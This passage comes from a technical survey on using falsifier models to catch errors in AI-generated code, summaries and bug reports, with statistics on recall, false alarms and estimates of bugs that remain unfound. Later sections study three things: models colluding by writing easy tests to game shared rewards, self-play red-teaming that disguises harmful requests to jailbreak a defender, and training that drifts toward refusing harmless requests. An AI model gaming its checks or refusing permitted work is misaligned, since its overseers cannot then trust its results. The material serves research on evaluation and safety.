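The falsifier then sees the summary for the first time and answers one yes-or-no question about each item. The answer for item 1 is no, so the falsifier submits that item as its attack. This replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with questions about specific things it can look for. When the falsifier is checking code, it also helps to provide the diff and not just the new code, because the diff shows the deleted lines, marked with minus signs.

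Fox and colleagues tested this procedure on the clinical notes. When the flaw was an omission, an ordinary judge ranked 57% of the pairs correctly. Giving the judge a list of facts from the transcript raised this only to 63%, but also requiring a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%.

The verdicts also have to be used individually, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. The researchers therefore flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. On one set of notes, this rule caught 20.6% of those with an omission, while averaging the same verdicts caught 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms. On the full set, the rule caught 24.6%, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single long prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. But the prompt doesn't name the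 missing fact, so somebody has to reread the whole note.

Even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. When a fact was missing from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note, the rule caught none of the 57 cases and the long prompt caught four. On notes from commercial products, with the thresholds unchanged, false alarms rose to 22.4% for the rule and 44.2% for the long prompt.

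A falsifier can also invent requirements. When Chen and colleagues had models write test suites from descriptions of programming problems, most of the suites rejected correct programs, usually because the expected output was wrong. Discarding every suite that rejected a known correct program reduced the rate of wrongful rejections from 58–92% to about 5% or less, but it removed at least 61% of the suites. A list of requirements should be tested the same way, on an output that people already accept as complete.

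The falsifier can **compare independent outputs**. Three other models summarise the same change without seeing each other's work. If one of them mentions the access check, the falsifier has a possible omission to check against the code. This takes little work when the outputs are short, but it misses anything that all the models leave out. Repeated samples from one model are a poor substitute for different models. When Chen and colleagues pooled ten samples from the same model, the pool contained at most 55% of the correct items, along with many wrong ones.

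**Score coverage beside accuracy.** Accuracy is the share of the proposer's statements that are true, and coverage is the share of required items that it reports:

```
accuracy = true statements / all statements made    = 1/1 = 100%
coverage = required items reported / required items = 1/2 = 50%
```

The proposer should have to reach a set level on both coverage and accuracy, and report every critical item. If its reward were the sum of the two scores, it could make up for a missing access check with several correct remarks about file formats. Rewarding coverage alone is no better, because an invented statement doesn't lower the coverage score. Fox and colleagues' coverage score ranked only 66% of the pairs correctly when the flaw was an added or altered fact, worse than any of their eight ordinary judges.

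Coverage also depends on who decides which details are critical. When two models graded the importance of details in the consultations without written criteria, their agreement was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written grading guide, agreement was 0.66, though that comparison used different models and more items.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

All four remedies need a reference to compare the output with, and that reference may also be incomplete. Fox and colleagues first considered using clinicians' notes as the standard for a complete note. When they had models check 98 of these against the transcripts, every one had at least one material discrepancy, and missing facts were the most common kind. They built their lists from the transcripts instead.

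A transcript or a code change contains everything that its summary could leave out, but often there is no such source. Suppose the download function never limited how many reports one user could fetch in an hour, and nobody thought to ask for a limit. Comparing the new version with the old one wouldn't reveal the gap, because neither has a limit. The falsifier might still think of the problem, but under the rules its attack fails because the proposer never promised a limit. Once somebody with authority over the program adds the requirement, the falsifier can enforce it. Until then, even a summary that meets every requirement or a program that passes every test can lack something its users badly need.

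## Measuring the errors found, the errors missed and the false alarms

### What silence is worth

A falsifier can both miss faults and raise false alarms, and both affect what its silence is worth. Suppose 30% of a proposer's programs are faulty. The falsifier's recall is 60%, so it raises an alarm on 60% of the faulty programs, and it also raises one on 20% of the correct ones. For 1,000 programs, that gives:

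| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Correct | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Of the 680 programs with no alarm, 120 (18%) are faulty. Of the 320 with an alarm, 180 (56%) are faulty. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 30% to 18%, which is useful but far from enough to show that the program works.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. If b is the share of programs that are faulty, r is recall and f is the share of correct programs that draw a false alarm, then

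```
odds of a fault after silence  = b/(1 − b) · (1 − r)/(1 − f)
odds of a fault after an alarm = b/(1 − b) · r/f
```

The odds start at 3 to 7. Silence multiplies them by 0.4/0.8, which halves them, and an alarm multiplies them by 0.6/0.2, which triples them. Changing only the recall gives this:

| Recall | Faulty among programs with no alarm | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 30% |
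| 40% | 24% | 46% |
| 60% | 18% | 56% |
| 80% | 10% | 63% |
| 95% | 3% | 67% |

At 20% recall, the falsifier is worthless, because it flags correct programs as often as faulty ones. Raising recall makes it much more likely that an unflagged program is correct, but improves the reliability of the alarms less. For the alarms to be trustworthy, the falsifier has to flag fewer correct programs. With recall still at 60%, cutting false alarms from 20% to 2% of correct programs makes 93% of alarms right, but 15% of the unflagged programs are still faulty.

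The share of alarms that are right also depends on the proposer. If only 5% of its programs are faulty, the original falsifier's alarms are right 14% of the time. So you can't compare two falsifiers by their share of valid reports if one worked on much cleaner code. Maintainers of good software get the highest proportion of false alarms. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

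### Breaking wrong contest solutions

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark that measures how often a model can find an input that makes a wrong program fail. It contains 324 wrong solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model receives a problem and a wrong solution, and writes a short program that prints an input. A script checks that the input follows the problem's rules. If it does, the model succeeds when the wrong solution and a correct one give different outputs.

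The researchers chose errors that are hard to find. They gave priority to solutions that had passed all the problem-setters' tests before another contestant found an input that made them fail. They discarded 58 of 403 candidates because random inputs exposed the error within a minute. They discarded another 21 because the solution failed only when the input contained one unlikely number, an error perhaps planted as bait for opponents.

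In February 2025, the best result was 8.9%, from OpenAI's o3-mini, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve about 49% of the problems itself. Showing it a correct solution raised the score only to 9.3%, a difference of about one program, and letting it run code up to ten times didn't help. So the hard part seems to have been finding an input that made the program fail.

If a falsifier had 9% recall and raised no false alarms, its finding no fault in a program would lower the chance of one only from 30% to 28%. The 9% figure is too pessimistic for ordinary programs because the researchers had removed the easy errors, and it comes from older models that are now far behind.

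REFUTE contains no correct programs, so it can't measure false alarms. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) points out the same gap in a later benchmark, UOJ-Bench. UOJ-Bench tests this skill on 479 faulty programs that standard tests expose and 1,046 that passed those tests before another user broke them. A model could call all of these programs faulty and be right each time without finding a counterexample. The paper's own benchmark, USACO-Judge, contains a mix of 900 accepted and rejected programs for 39 contest problems.

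Mixing in accepted programs creates another difficulty, because they aren't always correct. The 1,046 harder programs in UOJ-Bench had all been accepted once. If a falsifier breaks such a program, it has found an error that the tests missed, but a careless scorer will record a false alarm. *CodeHacker* (2026) addresses this by adding adversarial inputs to contest test sets and correcting flaws in the judging.

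### Four ways of finding logic bugs

Contest programs are short, and their problem statements specify exactly what the output should be. Real software is often long and lacks an exact specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) concerns bugs that break a rule the software is supposed to follow, often without causing a crash. The rule is usually implicit in the code, which makes the oracle problem, the difficulty of determining whether a program's behavior is correct, severe for these bugs.

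*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on 21 bugs that developers had already fixed in the database SQLite, the image library image-png and the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. The model received the code without the fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if one of those inputs made the unfixed and fixed versions behave differently. The researchers ran each method three times per bug and counted the bug as found if any run succeeded.

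The researchers compared four methods, all using Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, identifies possible bugs and tests whether they are real. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue step by step that the code obeys its rules, and looks for where the argument fails. Symbolic execution works out which inputs lead to which branches of the code, using symbols instead of specific values. Fuzzing runs the code on many generated inputs, here with the model's help. In the blind trials, the model had to work out the rules itself, while in the informed trials the researchers told it which rule the code broke.

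| Method | Found blind, of 21 | Found when told the rule, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution overstates its contribution, because the model found those bugs while reading the code and the symbolic engine confirmed only two.

Telling the model the rule raised the score for proofs from 8 to 21, a larger gain than switching between the two best methods. If you can write down what the code must never do, giving the falsifier that rule is probably the easiest way to raise its recall. The scores of models that were told the rule are therefore a poor guide to how well a falsifier would do with the code alone.

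Newer models did much better at blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Opus 5.5 found 13, according to a Russian news article on the study, *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026). Some of the improvement may come from memory, since the newer models could recall some of the old bugs without seeing the code.

The sample is also small. Eleven out of 21 is 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 72%. This interval assumes the bugs are independent, but nearly half of them come from SQLite. Even a score of 21 out of 21 is compatible with a true recall of 87%. The model was not penalized for wrong inputs, so the scores measure recall without any limit on false alarms.

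Such an answer key can be very incomplete. Antipov reports that, across all the models and methods, the researchers found 316 bugs in the old code that weren't among the 21. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and the researchers are reporting the other 127 to the developers. If they had treated every finding outside their list as a false alarm, they would have counted hundreds of real bugs against the models.

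### Alarms on correct programs

Measuring false alarms requires correct programs and a falsifier that hasn't been told they are correct. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) took 800 submissions to programming contests, some correct and some not, and repeatedly asked a model to fix any bugs. Each time, the model saw only the current version, without test results or a record of earlier changes. In one format it rewrote the whole program, and in the other it replaced one passage at a time. For the single-passage edits, they told the model that the program "may or may not contain bugs".

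The models often reported bugs in correct programs and then broke those programs by editing them. The repair rate is the chance that one round of editing makes a faulty program correct, and the damage rate is the chance that it makes a correct program faulty. The repair rates below come from runs that started with faulty programs, and the damage rates from runs that started with correct ones, with randomness turned off. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of programs that would have to be faulty before a round of editing repaired more programs than it broke.

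| Model and format | Repair rate | Damage rate | Faulty share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, single edits | 2.3% | 29.3% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole program | 10.1% | 16.5% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, single edits | 0.4% | 42.4% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whole program | 1.9% | 9.9% | 84% |

Wang-Lin and colleagues describe the rates of repair and damage as similar for whole-program edits, and in runs that started with faulty programs, Gemini repaired code slightly more often than it damaged it. With single edits, damage was far more common than repair in every case.

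Some runs never reached a stable answer. In one, Gemini marked `q *= l - k + 1` as an error and changed it to `q *= l - k`. In the next round it marked the new version as an error and changed it back. It gave a plausible reason both times.

The researchers also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that tracks the model's assessment of whether the code has a bug. When they suppressed it, the model stopped editing, so it neither damaged correct programs nor repaired faulty ones. Penalizing a falsifier for rejected attacks during training also pushes it to attack less, though ideally without stopping it altogether.

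Both models are small and old, and a current model with a test suite would surely do better. But the setup did not check whether a reported bug was real before the model acted on it. An adjudicator that required a failing input would have prevented most of the damage.

How often a model raises an alarm can also depend on what it is asked. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave models engineering designs for beams and disks, half of them valid and half with a load or speed that would make the part collapse or burst. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted six of 20 flawed beams in one format that asked for a full answer, but rejected all six when asked only whether the beam could carry the load. GPT-6-Luna raised too many false alarms to meet the paper's limit in any of the four full-answer formats. A recall figure therefore describes a model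 with a particular set of instructions, and is best measured with the instructions you plan to use.

### Refuting bug reports in stages

A bug report is a claim, so a falsifier can attack it. Agarwal set up such a process over 31 days for security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. The proposer is the model that reports a bug, and the falsifiers try to show that it isn't real.

Each report passed through four stages:

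1. One agent argued that the bug was real, while two others tried to refute it. The refuters saw only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning couldn't sway them.
2. Two agents argued for the bug and three against it, with different amounts of background information.
3. An agent tried to reproduce the bug by running the code.
4. A model from a different family reviewed a short summary.

The process rejected about 135 of about 171 candidates, or 79%. The first stage removed roughly 63% of the candidates, and the second removed about 42% of those left. The stage figures are rough because Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, working alone. On the two projects that used the final procedure from the start, it rejected 25 of 30 candidates.

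A rejection rate is weak evidence of the filter's quality, because a process that threw out four reports in five at random would have nearly the same rate. The outcomes are better evidence. The surviving work led to four entries in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, several merged fixes and a correction to the C++ standard, for about $250 in subscription costs. That shows many of the surviving reports were real, but Agarwal says he didn't measure recall, so we don't know how many real bugs the process threw away.

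He knows of at least one real bug that the agents rejected. They unanimously dismissed an overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to search for smaller triggers, found one of 4.8 kilobytes, and the bug now has an entry in the catalogue. Other rejected reports could also describe real bugs. One way to find out would be to slip confirmed bugs into the queue and count how many the refuters reject.

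The opposite mistake happened before Agarwal made the third stage compulsory. More than 80 agents worked on OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and all ten dedicated reviewers confirmed a reported flaw that would let an attacker learn about encrypted messages from the library's responses. A fresh agent compiled the library and ran three test cases. The two that should have differed if the flaw were real returned identical values, so the flaw didn't exist. The reviewers had all relied on the same wrong assumption about what happens after decryption.

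A report can also identify a real bug but misjudge its severity. Agarwal's agents lowered the severity score in eight of nine cases. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a similar pattern in 27 findings, 13 of which the model had rated too severe and one not severe enough. The bugs themselves seem to survive review more often than their severity ratings do. *mythos 10k vulns*, an online article, reports that 1,587 of 1,752 Claude Mythos findings (91%) survived review, though the reviewing firms were part of the same programme. People who work through reports in order of severity need to count exaggerated ratings as well as false alarms.

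### Planting errors to measure recall

You can't calculate recall without knowing how many errors there were to find. The usual way round this is to plant some:

1. Take programs that you have good reason to think are correct.
2. Put one error into each of half of them, and leave the others alone.
3. Run each changed program to confirm that it now fails on some valid input.
4. Shuffle the programs and give them to the falsifier without saying which are which.
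5. Divide the planted errors it finds by the number planted to get recall, and the alarms on unchanged programs by the number of those programs to get the false-alarm rate.

The third step matters because some changes that look like errors aren't. In the repaired `largest` function, changing `i <= n` back to `i < n` plants a real error. Changing the comparison does nothing:

```
if a[i] > result:  result = a[i]     # original
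if a[i] >= result: result = a[i]     # changed, but the answer is always the same
```

If you counted the second change as an error, you would mark the falsifier down for correctly staying silent.

A finding should count only if the falsifier identifies the planted error. A vague complaint about the right program could be luck, and any other error it reports may be real but previously unknown. If the falsifier finds 60 of 100 planted errors, its true recall is probably between 50% and 70%. Narrowing that range to five points either way would require planting about 370 errors.

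### Why planted errors may be easier

Recall on planted errors may overestimate recall on natural ones. A planted error usually stands out because the variable names, the comments and the rest of the code still reflect what the programmer meant. A programmer who misunderstands the task makes the same mistake in the code, the comments and probably the tests, so nothing in the file looks inconsistent.

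Natural errors that reach a falsifier have also survived earlier checks. The author reread the program, the compiler accepted it and it passed some tests, which removed the easy mistakes. Planted errors skip this filter unless you put them through the same checks. If a model plants the errors, they will be limited to the kinds it comes up with, and they may share a style that the falsifier learns to recognise, as Li and colleagues feared when they designed ATGEN.

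*Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) gives examples of natural errors. After experiments with planted bugs, the researchers asked nine models to turn plain descriptions into probabilistic programs, which describe data using random quantities. A large share of the programs that ran used the wrong statistical model. Unit tests flagged none of them, because every one compiled, ran and returned finite numbers. Testing a falsifier on planted bugs that crash the program would not measure its ability to find errors like these.

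Old bugs, like the 21 in Anthropic's test, occurred naturally and have confirmed fixes, but because people have already found them, they may be easier to find than the bugs that remain. A falsifier may also have memorized them. The best test cases are probably a proposer's own recent mistakes, confirmed by a reference program that the falsifier can't access.

The difference matters most if you use planted errors to estimate how many natural ones remain. Say you plant 50 errors in a codebase, and the falsifier finds 40 of them (80% recall) along with 24 natural ones. If its recall on natural errors is also 80%, there were 30 natural errors and six remain. If its recall on them is only 40%, there were 60 and 36 remain.

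### Estimating what remains from overlap

Before Claude Mythos examined curl, the project had used several other AI tools, leading to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Mythos still found a vulnerability, as *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports. For a few properties, you can prove that the code has them instead of estimating how many errors remain. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Where there is no proof, you can estimate the remaining errors by using two falsifiers that work separately.

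Say falsifier A finds 40 errors and falsifier B finds 30, with 12 in common. B found 12 of A's 40 errors, so its recall on them is 30%. If its recall is the same on all the other errors, the 30 it found are 30% of the total, which must be about 100. In general,

```
estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both
                = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100
```

Suppose one search finds 40 errors, a second finds 30, and 12 of these are the same. Together they found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, so about 42 are still unfound. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

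Chance alone makes the figure uncertain. With only 12 errors in common, a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130, so between about 7 and 70 errors could remain unfound.

False alarms also distort the estimate, because two falsifiers are unlikely to produce the same one. If five errors on each list were false alarms, the lists would contain 35 and 25 real errors, still with 12 in common, and the estimated total would fall from 100 to 73. Only attacks that an adjudicator has upheld should go into the formula. Someone also has to match the lists carefully, because treating two descriptions of one error as separate errors makes the overlap too small and the total too large.

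### Finders with similar habits

The formula assumes that B is no more likely to find an error that A found than one that A missed. This is rarely true, since some errors are obvious to everyone.

Suppose a codebase has 100 errors, half of them obvious and half subtle. A finds 35 of the obvious errors and 5 of the subtle ones, and B finds 27 and 3. Their totals are 40 and 30, as before, but now both find mostly obvious errors. A found 70% of the obvious errors, so A will also have found about 19 of B's 27, and almost none of the subtle ones will overlap. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 19, or about 63. Together they have found 51 different errors, so the estimate implies that about 12 are left, when there are actually 49.

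The general rule comes from averaging over errors. Let p be the chance that A finds a particular error, and q the chance that B does. For N errors, the expected overlap is N times the average of p × q, so the estimate is roughly

```
N · (average of p) · (average of q) / (average of p × q)
```

If p and q tend to be high for the same errors, the average of p × q is larger than the product of the two averages, and the estimate is too low. In the example, the averages are 0.4 and 0.3, so their product is 0.12, but the average of p × q is 0.192.

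Errors that neither falsifier can find are worse, because they don't affect the counts. If the first example had 100 more errors of this kind, the falsifiers would still find 40 and 30 errors, with 12 in common. The formula would still estimate a total of 100, although there would be 200 errors and 142 would remain unfound. Two copies of one model could find the same 40 errors and nothing else, and the formula would then estimate a total of 40, with none left, even if both had missed many others.

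When the falsifiers are similar, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. Finders that work in very different ways reduce the problem. You can also estimate each kind of error separately, so that a large overlap among crashes doesn't hide a small one among logic bugs.

### A fuzzer and a language model on the same code

In October 2026, Google's security research team, Project Zero, published *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), which compares the results of two bug finders, Fuzzilli and BigSleep, on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates random JavaScript programs. BigSleep, which is built on a language model, reviews new code once a day and writes test cases for the bugs it finds.

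Even counting the bugs was difficult. From April to September 2026, Fuzzilli filed 316 reports and BigSleep 441. Counting only vulnerabilities reversed the order, to 178 for Fuzzilli and 95 for BigSleep. Many of those were duplicates or needed no action, so Groß counted only vulnerabilities that had led to at least one fix, which left 37 for Fuzzilli and 45 for BigSleep.

The overlap in the specific bugs reported was 25%. Groß says this way of counting tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix a bug after the first report, so the other tool can no longer find it. Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, to test whether each tool could in principle find what the other had found. In these experiments, the overlap was about 60%.

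The table applies both percentages to the 37 and 45 vulnerabilities. A percentage overlap can mean a share of everything that either tool found or a share of one tool's list, and the choice makes a large difference. (The figures are calculated before rounding.)

| Overlap | As a share of | Found by both | Estimated total | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Everything either tool found | 16 | 102 | 36 |
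| 25% | Fuzzilli's 37 | 9 | 180 | 107 |
| 60% | Everything either tool found | 31 | 54 | 3 |
| 60% | Fuzzilli's 37 | 22 | 75 | 15 |

The same two lists therefore give estimates of 3 to 107 undiscovered vulnerabilities. The estimates in the 25% rows are probably too high, because early fixes hide part of the overlap. Those in the 60% rows use a figure from an experiment on other bugs, and they could still be too low if both tools find the same easy vulnerabilities and miss the same hard ones. But a fuzzer and a language model may have opposite strengths, which would reduce the overlap and raise the estimate.

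Groß doesn't estimate how many vulnerabilities remain, which seems wise given the table. He concludes that developers should run both tools because each finds a substantial share of vulnerabilities that the other can't, which is true at either percentage.

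## When both models share the same mistakes

A falsifier helps only if it catches errors that the proposer misses. Suppose each model misses 20% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the proposer misses 200. If the two models' misses are independent, the falsifier catches 160 of those and both miss 40, or 4% of the total. If the falsifier instead misses three quarters of those 200, it catches only 50 and both miss 150, or 15% of the total. The falsifier catches 80% of all errors in both cases, but the share it catches of the errors the proposer missed falls from 80% to 25%.

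Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

```
missed by both = m₁·m₂ + ρ · √( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) )
```

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of errors that the two models miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When both shares are 20%, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so if both models miss the same 15% of errors, the correlation is about 0.69.

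### Telling three failures apart

A falsifier may stop finding errors because the proposer has improved, or because of one of three problems. The models may share a false belief about what the task requires, so the falsifier doesn't recognise the error. They may be colluding, with the falsifier submitting trivial attacks because both roles earn reward that way. Or, if one model plays both roles, training may have collapsed into self-consistency, where the model withstands its own attacks but not necessarily attacks from other models.

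| Failure | What the training data show | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared false belief | The models agree with each other and with an answer key that one of them wrote | Test both on questions whose answers come from elsewhere |
| Collusion | Attacks are valid but almost never succeed, and both roles earn high rewards | Run the falsifier's attacks on programs with planted bugs |
| Collapse to self-consistency | Attacks succeed less and less often, as they would against an improving proposer | Bring in a falsifier or a proposer from a separate training run |

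### A misreading that running the code can't correct

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) planted false beliefs in a model to see whether self-play would remove them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, to read "at most n" as "less than n" and to count "the k-th smallest" from zero, so that it took the "1st smallest" number to be the second smallest.

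The model then trained on tasks it had written. Each task had a one-sentence specification, a program and an input, and the model made eight attempts to predict the right output from the specification and the input alone. The researchers trained it on the answers that matched an answer key, but only for tasks where one to seven of the eight answers matched. This loop has no falsifier, and the answer key acts as the adjudicator.

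A task with the first misreading might look like this:

```
# Specification: count the prices that are at most the limit.
def count(prices, limit):
    return sum(1 for p in prices if p < limit)    # should be <=

count([4, 7, 9], 7)    # returns 1, but the right answer is 2
```

Running the program gives an answer key of 1, which is what the model already believes. The key matched the misreading on all 431 first-round tasks of this kind that the researchers could check. Running code shows only what the code does, so it can't establish what the specification means.

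The researchers compared several sources for the key. One was a program written from the same specification by a copy of the model without the planted misreadings. They also tracked false beliefs that the model already had about Python, such as that `round(54.5)` gives 55. (Python rounds ties to the even number, so it gives 54.) The table shows how often the model's answers followed each belief on questions where the belief is wrong:

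| False belief | Source of the answer key | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At most n" means less than n | The model's own program | 75–92% | 81–88% |
| "At most n" means less than n | A program by the unaltered copy | 75–92% | 26–61% |
| "k-th smallest" counts from zero | A program by the unaltered copy | 100% | 96% (after six rounds) |
| Python rounds 54.5 to 55 | The model's own prediction, unchecked | 61–62% | 42–67% |
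| Python rounds 54.5 to 55 | Running the program | 61–62% | 4% |

Running the program worked for rounding because the question was about what Python does. For "at most", only the unaltered copy's key raised the share of correct answers, from 5% or less to between 23% and 58%. Chauhan and colleagues call this an upper bound because they chose a copy they knew didn't have the misreading, which someone choosing a second model in practice wouldn't know.

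A mostly correct answer key helped little on "k-th smallest" tasks. In the first round of one run, the key was right on 395 of 428 tasks, but the model almost never gave the right answer in eight tries, so there was almost nothing to train on. When a model makes the same mistake this consistently, it probably needs to be trained on some correct answers from another source.

Even the successful correction had a side effect. Nearly all the tasks the model wrote included the limit in the list, so the corrections taught it to count one more value. When the limit was missing from the list, it then began counting a value above it, such as counting 17 as "at most 16". In the run that went furthest, correct answers reached 88% when the limit was in the list, but the share of answers that were too high rose from 7% to 46% when it was absent. A test with only questions where the old belief led to a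 wrong answer would have missed this.

The researchers tried asking for the missing cases. The model with the planted misreadings wrote 2,061 checkable tasks, and the limit was in the list in every one. It often put the request into the specification instead, with wording such as "the cap value itself does not count", which makes the misreading correct. An independent answer key can't help then, because the task has changed. The unaltered model did this too, but it also left the limit out of the list in 27% of its tasks.

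These results come from one small model and a short training loop, and the planted misreadings were unusually uniform. But the "at most" result is hard to avoid, because running a program that contains the misreading will never contradict it.

### Why a model writes easy tests for its own code

Models can collude without holding a false belief. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, describe how collusion can arise when one model writes both programs and tests and can see its own code. Writing a weak test lowers the model's reward for the test but raises its reward for the program that passes it.

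Their reward formulas show why this is a problem. A program's reward is the share of tests it passes. A set of tests earns half a point if all its tests are valid, plus half the share that the program fails. (This leaves out past failures, which also count once an archive of them exists.) For valid tests, the rewards are:

| Program passes | Program's reward | Tests' reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
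| All the tests | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Half the tests | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| None of the tests | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model that collects both the proposer's and the falsifier's rewards gets the most when the program passes every test, and the simplest way to achieve that is to write easy tests. A separate falsifier has the opposite incentive, because it gets the most reward when the program fails every test.

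The usual precaution is to hide the code and have the model write tests from the problem description alone, but then it can't target the bugs in a particular program. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a program had to find sets of three numbers that add up to zero, without listing any set twice. The program passed the human-written tests but mishandled repeats. During training, the falsifier learned to expose this bug by submitting lists such as [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1].

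Code-A1 uses two separately trained models, so the falsifier can read the code without sharing the proposer's reward. Average scores on three programming benchmarks were:

| Model size | Untrained | Human-written tests | One model, code hidden | Two models (Code-A1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

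Two models scored higher than one at every size, but by only 0.3 points at the largest, and they need twice as many parameters. The falsifier's score, which combines the accuracy of its tests with the share of planted bugs they catch, was barely higher than the single model's (19.74 against 19.52 at the largest size). Letting the falsifier read the code does seem to help, because when the researchers hid it in the smallest Code-A1 system, the average score fell from 56.95 to 55.00, below the single model's.

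The comparison provides less evidence about collusion itself, because the single model never saw its own code. Training the two models separately wouldn't remove a mistake they share, since both start as copies of the same model. Code-A1 deals with this by checking every test against a known correct program and replacing any wrong expected output.

### One model as attacker and defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to safety with a method called Self-RedTeam. A single model plays both the attacker (the falsifier) and the defender (the proposer). Each round starts with a harmful or harmless request, which the falsifier rewrites to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. The proposer responds, and another model, WildGuard, judges the response. The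 falsifier wins if the proposer gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Both roles reason in private before they write.

Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, the proposer responds safely to every prompt, as judged by the reward model. In the proof, a harmful answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0 and any other safe answer scores at least 0. If any prompt drew a harmful answer, the falsifier could send that prompt every time and hold the proposer's score at −1. The proposer could then do better by refusing everything and scoring 0, so the two strategies wouldn't be an equilibrium.

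The trained models did become safer. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate of disguised harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 16.9% to 8.0%, compared with 12.2% after training against a fixed set of attacks. The success rate of PAIR, an automated attack that repeatedly refines its prompt, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. An attack spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%, so the trained model was far from the equilibrium in the theorem.

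### The criticism of May 2026

The proof works because refusing everything is always safe. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out that refusing everything can itself be an equilibrium. If the falsifier sends only prompts for which no answer scores better than a refusal, the proposer has no reason to do anything else, and the falsifier can't push the proposer's score below 0. A perfect proposer, which answers every harmless request helpfully and refuses every harmful one, also scores 0 against those prompts. Reaching an equilibrium therefore doesn't show whether the proposer is perfect or refuses everything.

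La Malfa and colleagues also object that both roles share the same weights. When an attack succeeds, training makes the model more likely to write that attack and, in the same update, less likely to give the response that let it succeed. They argue that these changes interfere with each other, leaving a model whose attacks no longer test its defences much. They show mathematically that a change to one role can affect the other, but not that training must collapse.

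Their remedy is to freeze the original model and train a small set of extra weights for each role. They tested the resulting falsifiers on 100 harmful requests against the same untrained Qwen models:

| Model size | Self-RedTeam falsifier succeeds | Falsifier with separate weights succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 18% | 35% |
| 7 billion | 9% | 24% |

Because the target is the same in each row, the difference must come from the falsifiers. But freezing the original model also changes how each role learns, so separation may not explain the whole difference. Training two full copies would be a cleaner test.

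Separate weights clearly helped the smallest proposer. Disguised harmful requests succeeded against it 12.2% of the time, compared with 23.4% under Self-RedTeam. At 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam did better on five of the seven measures of resistance to harmful requests. The case for separate weights is therefore much stronger for small models.

The published version of the Self-RedTeam paper doesn't mention the criticism, but an appendix limits the theorem to proposers that answer harmless requests. This rules out refusing everything, but the original proof depends on that strategy as the proposer's fallback. To repair the proof, you would have to assume that some permitted proposer responds safely to every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one. The appendix also stresses that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

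The penalty for refusing harmless requests mostly worked. The 14-billion-parameter model complied with 96.9% of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 99.2%. But a Llama model trained without private reasoning complied with only 52.8%, so this kind of training risks making models refuse too much.

### How often models fail together

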